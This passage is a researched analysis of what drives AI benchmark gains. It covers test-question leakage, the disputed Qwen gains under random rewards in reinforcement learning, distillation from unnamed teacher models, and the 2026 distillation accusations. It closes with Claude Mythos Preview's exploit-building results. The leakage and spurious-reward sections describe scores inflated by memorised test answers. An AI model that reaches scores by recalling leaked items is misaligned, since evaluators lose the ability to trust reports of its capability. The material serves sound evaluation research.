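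An overlap count can estimate q, the share of test questions that leaked, but not how much the leak raised the model's accuracy on those questions or on the rest. If q is 20% and the leak raised accuracy on the leaked questions from 90% to 95%, the benchmark score rises by only 1 point (0.2 × 5). If the leak also taught the model something that raised its accuracy on the other questions by 3 points, the total rise is 3.4 points (1 + 0.8 × 3).

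Scoring only the questions that weren't leaked does not solve the problem. In this example the model scores 95% on the leaked questions and 76.25% on the others, a gap of almost 19 points, but leaked questions may be easier to begin with. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data, perhaps because simple tasks come up more often. The remaining questions may also include reworded leaks that the audit missed, or training on the leaked questions may have helped the model answer the others.

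A leak is likely to have little effect when the model can already solve most of the questions, since a model that would score 97% without the leak can gain at most 3 points. The effect may also be small if the questions appeared only once or twice in a huge dataset, if the answers are long, or if the questions leaked without their solutions.

Even a large gain from leaked test questions may be smaller than the gain from ordinary training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen model. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Replacing part of that data with three copies of every test question raised the average to 53.3%, while training on 1.2 million clean examples instead raised it to 61.2%.

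To explain a capability gain, we need to know how much leakage raised the scores of both the old and new models. If a leak added 4 points to each score, none of the gain came from the leak. But the same leak can help a larger model more, as it did in the MATH experiment. Part of the gain then comes from the interaction between scale and leakage.

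## A disputed gain: Qwen models that improved under random rewards

Post-training can revive the effect of leaked questions, a possibility central to a dispute over Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2025, one of these models gained more than 20 points on a mathematics benchmark after training that rewarded its answers at random. The rewards contained no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something else.

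### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a form of post-training for tasks where a program can check the answer. The model first writes several answers to the same question, 16 in this case. The program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A training algorithm, here one called GRPO, then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

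advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm changes the weights to make tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in the other answers less likely. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

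With random rewards, a wrong answer is as likely to have a positive advantage as a correct one. If a model usually answers correctly, most of the answers it is rewarded for are correct, but so are most of the answers it is penalised for, and on average the two effects cancel out.

### The scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500. The model scored 49.4% before training.

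| What earned a reward | Gain (points) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the random and wrong rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its score fell from 32.5% to 26.8% with random rewards but rose to 38.6% with correct ones.

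There are four main explanations for the Qwen result:

| Explanation | What the training changed | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning habits from pretraining | The model uses a good method more often | Gains on new problems that suit the method |
| Leaked questions | The model recalls memorised answers more readily | Gains only on leaked benchmarks |
| Answer format | The model answers in the way the grader expects | A better prompt gives much the same gain without training |
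| Bias in the algorithm | The model does more of whatever it already tended to do | A different algorithm gives no gain |

The last explanation is compatible with any of the others, because a bias towards a model's existing tendencies improves its performance only if those tendencies are useful. Shao and colleagues think the algorithm amplified a reasoning habit, while their main critics think it amplified the recall of memorised material.

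### A low starting score

Part of the gain comes from the prompt used for the 49.4% baseline. Shao and colleagues also tested the untrained model with other prompts:

| Prompt | Score before training | Answers the grader could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| A short label saying that this is a maths problem | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| The prompt of Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
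| The prompt of another training project, SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 7.6 when measured from a baseline of 63.2%, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 to 15.3. Random rewards add only 2 points when measured from the placeholder text's score. These comparisons are rough because the trained model still used the default prompt, and a better prompt might have raised its score too.

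Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found low starting scores in most of the seven reinforcement learning papers they checked, including this one. In several papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in a standard evaluation. They took the standard scores from other publications and did not retest both models under the same conditions, so their comparison casts doubt on the reported gains but does not show how large the real gains were.

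Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced the problem to Qwen's chat template, a fixed layout of markers that presents the question as part of a conversation. The base model had never trained on this layout and scored much lower with it. Most of the apparent learning restored the score the model already had without the template.

Formatting explains some of this. If the grader marked unreadable answers wrong, about 63% of the readable answers under the default prompt were correct, so perfect formatting alone could have raised the score to about that level. The reward for boxed answers raised it to almost exactly the same level, but this may be a coincidence, since the reward stopped helping when Shao and colleagues also required answers to contain no Python code. The placeholder text also scored 7 points higher than Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt despite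 producing fewer readable answers, so the prompts must have affected how the model solved the problems as well as how it presented the answers.

### Reasoning in code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. About 61% of the answers with code were correct, compared with 28% of those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the extra code answers had been as accurate as the earlier ones, this increase would have raised the score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

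That estimate assumes that using code improves answers, but the model may simply have used code on easier problems. Shao and colleagues therefore made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen's score rose by 15 points without any training, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell by almost 22. But meaningless text raised Qwen's score by more, so part of the 15-point gain may have come from changing a bad prompt.

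When answers containing Python received no reward, rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score by as much as before, so writing code cannot be the only behavior that helps. Avoiding repetition may be another. The model tended to repeat itself, and rewarding it only for avoiding repetition also improved its score.

### Completing questions from memory

To look for leakage, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first part of each question and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. The table shows the results for the first 60%:

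| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. So it had almost certainly seen many of the questions before, probably with their solutions.

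The gains partly follow the same pattern. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while on AIME 2025 every reward except the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, AIME is a very small test, and the later edition may differ in ways other than its release date.

MinervaMath doesn't fit the pattern. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that MinervaMath and MATH-500 showed the largest changes after training with misleading rewards, yet Qwen could complete almost none of MinervaMath's questions. The model may have memorised the answers without the wording of the questions, but the gain could also have had another cause.

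Leakage alone cannot explain the gain, because the leaked questions were already in the model's training data when it scored 49.4%. Anyone who attributes the gain to leakage must therefore claim that random rewards made the model better at using what it remembered. Repeating the training on a version of Qwen that had never seen MATH-500 would test this directly, but nobody has built such a version.

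### New arithmetic problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues instead tested the model on problems that could not have leaked. They generated arithmetic expressions with a chosen number of steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on another 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems.

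The exact answers often have many decimals, so the model would almost never have earned an all-or-nothing reward. The researchers gave partial credit instead:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one (the original formula adds a tiny number to |b| to avoid dividing by zero). An answer of 100.5 when the correct answer is 100 earns about 0.75.

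With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these gains mostly disappeared on the ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The researchers conclude that these results rule out strong mathematical ability as the explanation and suggest leakage.

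This conclusion goes too far, because the generated arithmetic problems do not test the same skill as MATH-500. In a MATH-500 algebra or geometry problem, the model has to find a method, and the calculation is often short. In the arithmetic problems, the method is already written out, and the hard part is calculating accurately over many steps. A habit of setting up problems in code would help much less with these, even if it accounted for the whole MATH-500 gain. The experiment also changed the training questions and the type of reward, so leakage was not the only difference.

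The paper's explanation of how the algorithm works also does not distinguish leakage from skill. According to the paper, random rewards reinforce tokens the model is already confident about, and leakage made the model much more confident on MATH-500 than on ten-step arithmetic. But confidence from real skill should have the same effect. A better test would use new competition problems that match MATH-500 in topic and difficulty, just as GSM1k provides new problems that match GSM8K.

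### Gains without signs of leakage

*Mirage or Method?* has the best evidence that leakage doesn't fully explain the gain. It used puzzles from the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a benchmark of reasoning with unfamiliar rules. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B could complete a single question when given its beginning, but both could often solve the puzzles within several attempts.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
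|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2% | 60.4% |
| Random | 53.6% | 69.2% |
| Correct | 82.4% | 76.0% |

On puzzles that the models could rarely solve, random rewards generally did nothing or made them worse. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on whether the model is already good at the task. The evidence for Qwen is fairly strong, but judging by the scores, the test had about 250 questions, so chance alone could account for most of Llama's 8.8 points. Better formatting may also have contributed, because rewarding only the format raised Qwen's score by 10 points.

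Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, similarly argue that random rewards help strong models. In one of their runs, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before the training became unstable and the score collapsed. This shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out leakage, since Chen and colleagues note signs of MATH-500 leakage in both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1.

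Their mathematical argument has a gap too. If n of G answers are correct, they calculate the useful signal that random rewards destroy on average as:

expected loss = n × (G − n) / G

But this is exactly the amount of useful signal that correct rewards would have provided. On average, random rewards provide none of it, however strong the model is. The random variation around this average shrinks as n approaches G, which could explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

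### Bias in the training algorithm

If random rewards cancel out on average, something else must push the model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues suspect clipping, a limit in GRPO that stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its value when the model wrote the current batch of answers. A token that starts at 2% reaches the limit at 2.4%, but one that starts at 85% can never reach it, because its limit would be 102%. Clipping therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, which makes the model more likely to do what it already tended to do.

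Experiments have given conflicting results on whether clipping produces the gain. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the average improvement disappeared, although some runs still reached high scores by chance. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with nearly the same settings, it often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Results vary so much from run to run that settling the question would take many more repetitions.

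Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary random part of each update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small but consistent effect adds up over hundreds of updates, while the random part has no consistent direction and largely cancels out.

The choice of algorithm seems to matter. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that performance stayed flat under random rewards with two simpler algorithms, while GRPO and a related method could raise or lower it considerably. On a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO still favoured the options that were more likely at the start.

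### Looking inside the model

Yan and colleagues looked for signs of memorization in the model's internal workings. They first measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the tokens in a text. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 questions but rose on the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both rose.

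They then copied internal signals from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, to see which layers restored the correct answers. The results suggested that the model retrieves an answer in layers 18 to 20. The researchers could raise or lower its performance on the benchmarks they considered leaked by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers.

These experiments show that the neurons influence the gain, but the claim that the model is using memory depends on how the study chose its questions. It counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model got right because of better formatting or more use of code would also count. On LiveMathBench, which was free of leakage, scores rose slightly, and the same questions improved under correct, wrong and random rewards. Yan and colleagues attribute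 this to better formatting and abilities the model already had. This control suggests that at least a small part of the effect does not require leakage.

### What remains supported

The random rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so the model must already have had most of what it needed for the higher score. In the broad sense, the gain was therefore elicitation. Some of the 21.4 points came from a prompt that made the untrained model look worse than it was. Qwen's training data also clearly included many MATH-500 questions, but no experiment has measured how many points this contributed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, also describes the cause as unresolved.

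Shao and colleagues have become more definite about what the gains mean. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they put clipping first and state that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They do not mention leakage in the abstract.

RLVR can do more than this. On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, *Mirage or Method?* reports that correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 1.5% to 42.6%, while random rewards raised it only to 10.2%. On MATH-500, correct rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only 7.7 points more than random ones. The 29.1-point gain is measured against the untrained model, while the 7.7 points are the part that came from the rewards being correct. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers testing a new reinforcement learning method include a comparison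 with random rewards and repeat the test on several families of models.

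## Training on the outputs of a stronger model

Distillation, unlike training on random rewards, can give a model a great deal of information about the right answers. A student model can learn abilities from its teacher that the student's developer never worked out how to produce. If the developer does not name the teacher, the gain looks like the result of a better training method.

### From matching probabilities to copying text

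Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used "distillation" to mean compressing a large network, or a group of them, into a small one. An image classifier gives a probability to every possible label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels also carry information. For a picture of a BMW, a good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. A student network trained only on the correct labels doesn't get this information.

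Such small numbers hardly affect ordinary training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a temperature, T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, and qᵢ is the resulting probability. Suppose the scores are 10 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot" (invented numbers). At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%. The student learns to match these flatter probabilities at the same temperature, then runs at T = 1 in normal use.

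On a test of recognizing handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, a method called distillation, it made 74. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network that made 146 errors was trained without any of the usual techniques against overfitting.

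In a second experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one number that controlled how readily it answered "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They chose the adjustment using the test itself, so the figure is slightly inflated, but the student had still learned most of what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits. Searching a student's training data for examples of a task can therefore miss an ability that came from the teacher.

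Today "distillation" usually means training on text that a stronger model wrote. The original method trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this does not work with commercial models, because customers receive only the text. Each token in that text is a single choice from the teacher's distribution, so it carries less information than the probabilities would, but a long worked solution shows the student a method as well as an answer.

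Lambert prefers the term "synthetic data", which also covers less direct uses of a teacher. A strong model can clean up existing text, write exercises or grade the student's answers. The student may then depend on the teacher without imitating its answers.

### The compute missing from the student's account

The formula 6 × N × D counts the compute a student needs to learn from its training tokens, but not the compute that went into producing them. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the estimate for DeepSeek-R1's training compute is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 4 billion tokens of its output are enough for distillation. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. For a student with 7 billion parameters, this gives:

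learning from the text: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

generating the text: 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Generating the text takes nearly twice as much compute as training the student on it, even if the developer discards none of it, and training R1 took about 24,000 times as much. The compute counted for the student normally includes pretraining its base model and training it on the text, but not generating the text or training R1.

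Leaving out the teacher's compute can make a student look more efficient than it is. Suppose a student used 10²³ FLOP in total and performs as well as a scaling curve predicts for 10²⁴, an apparent compute-equivalent gain of 10. If its teacher used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the two together used about four times as much compute as the curve predicts for this performance. The developer found a way to copy the capability with little compute, but may not be able to create it from scratch as efficiently.

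An estimate of how quickly a capability will spread should leave out the teacher's compute, because an existing teacher can train any number of students. The teacher's compute should be included when the question is whether the developer could have reached the capability first. The company effects that Mertens and colleagues estimated include access to a good teacher, so they mix the two cases.

### R1 and its Qwen students

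DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, openly distilled R1 into several smaller models, including four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
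| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student lost a great deal of R1's ability on MATH, AIME and GPQA. In log-odds, it is 1.9 below R1 on MATH, 2.3 below on AIME and 2.5 below on GPQA after correcting for guessing. The loss on MATH looks much smaller in percentage points, at 13 compared with 51 on AIME, because R1 scores so close to 100% on MATH.

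Epoch AI also found that the students needed several times less pretraining compute than other models to reach a given GPQA score, but orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score. This large a gap between benchmarks suggests that the MATH result doesn't measure general efficiency. Training on R1's solutions prepares a model very well for mathematics tests, and the Qwen models' training data probably already included many MATH questions. The comparison also leaves out the extra compute the students use to reason at length before answering.

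The table does not include the students' scores before distillation, so it alone cannot show how much they gained from R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the students outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. To isolate R1's contribution, a researcher would also have to train the same Qwen models on equally long solutions from another source.

### The accusations of 2026

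The models distilled from R1 have a known teacher, but most disputes concern teachers that the developer has not named. After R1's release in early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning text from its models. According to Just Security, a law and policy publication, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models.

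Anthropic published figures the same month. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Its September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven laboratories and gives much larger numbers:

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
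|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | | |

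(All the counts are minimums. The seventh laboratory, SenseTime, has no count either.)

The totals cover different periods, so they are not comparable. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high. Anthropic may also have chosen unusually busy weeks. In June, its figure for Alibaba was much lower. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reported 28.8 million exchanges for April to June. Either the volume rose steeply in the summer or Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed.

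Exchanges with Claude also didn't necessarily become training data. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's exchanges were requests from their own customers that the companies passed on to Claude. Anthropic says both companies trained on Claude's responses, but not what share of the exchanges they used. Zhipu used Claude partly to grade answers and clean up data. Anthropic is more specific about Alibaba, naming Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as the models it says the company trained on Claude's reasoning.

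US officials have made broader claims. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argues that distillation lets foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies put into collecting outputs but not how much their models improved as a result.

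The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned Global Times. In September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions for ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

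China's foreign ministry replied that the accusations were unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry also called the accusations groundless, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

### R1's training and the advisory's dates

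The agencies allege that DeepSeek used American models to train both R1 and the earlier V3. DeepSeek attributes most of R1's reasoning ability to reinforcement learning. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from V3's base model without showing it any worked solutions. An automatic checker rewarded correct answers and the required layout. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when it gave its most common answer from several attempts. Part of the rise was a jump late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length.

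R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that one round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, a mixture of the model's own best answers and material unrelated to reasoning.

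R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only 1.9 points more than R1-Zero, so the added examples can hardly explain R1's success on that benchmark, whoever wrote them. The examples may have mattered more for writing and general conversation, where R1-Zero was weak.

DeepSeek's experiment shows only that R1-Zero did not need a teacher's solutions after pretraining. If V3's base model had already trained on another model's solutions, reinforcement learning could have built on what the base model learned from them.

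The advisory's list of teachers doesn't fit the original R1 well. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models that the agencies list as teachers came out later:

| Listed teacher | Release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
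| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

None of these could have helped train the original R1. The last three also came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say the distillation ended. The agencies may have meant later versions, because DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, but they do not specify any.

Of the models the advisory lists, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time. Either could have supplied facts, a writing style or short solutions, but neither was trained to produce the long, self-correcting reasoning that made R1 famous. OpenAI's o1, the obvious candidate for a source of that reasoning, is not on the list. The advisory therefore adds little to the case that R1's original reasoning ability came from an American model, though DeepSeek may have distilled American models for later releases.

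Release dates also limit how much distillation could have contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. K3 was public by 23 July, when *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claims and that some credited K3's technical innovations. Six weeks is long enough for some post-training, but Fable 5 could hardly have shaped most of K3's pretraining. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot in late September.

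### How much distillation contributed

In April 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was that distillation can make a developer's compute several times more effective, though it described the evidence as weak. Besides R1's students, it cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Olmo 3's developers made other improvements too, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. The third example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do noticeably worse on tests of factual knowledge.

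These examples measure different savings (pretraining compute, tokens and parameters), so they can't be combined into one number. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, except perhaps on narrow tasks.

Lambert thinks distillation helps but is not a crucial factor in the post-training of Chinese models. He considers the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. But using such data well is difficult, and a stronger teacher sometimes makes the student worse.

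On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens. That is not far below the 4 billion that are enough to distil R1, so their volume alone doesn't make them negligible. A better argument for dismissing them is that DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model by then, so it had less to learn. Anthropic reports that its experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Lambert was writing seven months before the September report, in which DeepSeek's count was 80 times as high.

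Very large counts are just as hard to interpret. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to at least 1.5 trillion tokens, hundreds of times more than the models distilled from R1 needed. But each exchange in a long programming session may repeat most of the earlier conversation, so there could be far less new text.

The main argument that a stronger model's outputs play a limited role is that today's best models need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts, which a teacher's text cannot replace. Such text helps most at the start, when a weak model still earns few rewards. Developers have other ways to get started, such as paying experts to write solutions or fine-tuning the model on the best of its many attempts. R1-Zero began reinforcement learning without any example solutions, though it had a strong base model.

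Much of the disagreement is about how to credit this interaction. Suppose a model solves none of a set of problems, and reinforcement learning alone leaves it at zero because the model never earns a reward. Training on a teacher's examples alone raises its score to 5%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 60%. Adding only the teacher's examples raises the score by 5 points, but removing them from the full process lowers it by 60, so someone could call distillation either a minor aid or indispensable. If the developer could have bought equally good examples from human experts, doing without the teacher would have taken more money and time but might not have lowered the score.

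A student model can also overtake its teacher if its developer adds better data or further reinforcement learning. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that Chinese developers can never get ahead because they distil American models. Lambert offers a counterexample from Anthropic, whose mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because of good distillation from Opus.

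Restricting access to a teacher model could provide a rough test of how much other models' gains depend on its outputs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in October 2026 that, in early results, new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If Claude's outputs were essential, the affected companies' progress should slow. But they could use stored data or other teachers for some time, so the lack of an immediate slowdown would not show that distillation was unimportant.

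### Recognising an unnamed teacher

Anthropic identified the laboratories from account and network records, not from similarities between their models and Claude. In February it found that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Such records can show that a company collected a model's outputs, but showing that it trained on them requires evidence from inside the company. Measuring the effect of that training requires a comparison with a model trained without those outputs.

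An outsider without these records has to look for traces of the teacher in the student's answers. The most striking trace is the student naming another company when asked who made it. This is weak evidence, because the web contains many conversations with well-known chatbots. If 30% of distilled models would make this mistake, along with 15% of models trained on web data but not distilled, an observer who started at even odds should put the probability of distillation at 67%.

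Similar wording, layout or habits of reasoning can provide more evidence, especially if they recur across thousands of answers. The comparison needs other models as a control, because if several models of the same age resemble the suspected teacher equally closely, they may all have absorbed a style that became common online. Two models can also resemble each other because they both learned from a third.

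Shared mistakes are usually more informative than shared correct answers, since good models agree on correct answers anyway. Suppose two models both fail the same 200 four-option questions. If each picked among the three wrong options at random, they would choose the same one about 67 times, with a standard deviation of about 7, so agreement on 100 would be far beyond chance. In practice, models choose some wrong options much more often than others, so even unrelated models agree more often than this. The agreement is therefore evidence of training on outputs only if the suspected pair agree more often than either does with unrelated models of similar ability.

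All three kinds of evidence are weakened because people post chatbot answers on websites and in public datasets, where a developer can collect them without ever using the teacher. Stronger evidence would be a trait the web could not have supplied, such as errors peculiar to a model released after the student's web data was collected. A provider could also plant a rare, harmless pattern in the answers it gives to suspicious accounts, then check whether a new model reproduces it.

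Whether the teacher's text was requested deliberately or collected from the web matters less for attribution, because part of the student's ability may depend on the teacher's compute in both cases. A developer can truthfully deny having queried a rival's model, yet some of its own model's gain may still come from that rival's outputs on the web.

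## A disputed jump: Claude Mythos Preview

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot retrain and probe Claude Mythos Preview as they can Qwen models, whose weights Alibaba publishes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from general release because of its hacking skills. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. Anthropic has not published the model's size or training compute.

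Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported a leap in cybersecurity skills and a break in the trend of overall capability across the company's models. The two claims rest on different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

### Exploiting known flaws

A cyberattack usually requires finding a flaw in a program and then building an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these two skills separately because the evidence on building exploits is much better.

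Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into a cyber version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sets of tests, one of which Anthropic wrote and ran itself. Another, ExploitGym, includes flaws that probably cannot be fully exploited, so even a perfect model would score well below 100%. Epoch AI assumed a maximum achievable score of 65% and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

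Outside testers also found a gain. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports giving several models up to 100 million tokens each to work through a simulated 32-step attack. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit. AISI called the result a step up in a field already improving rapidly.

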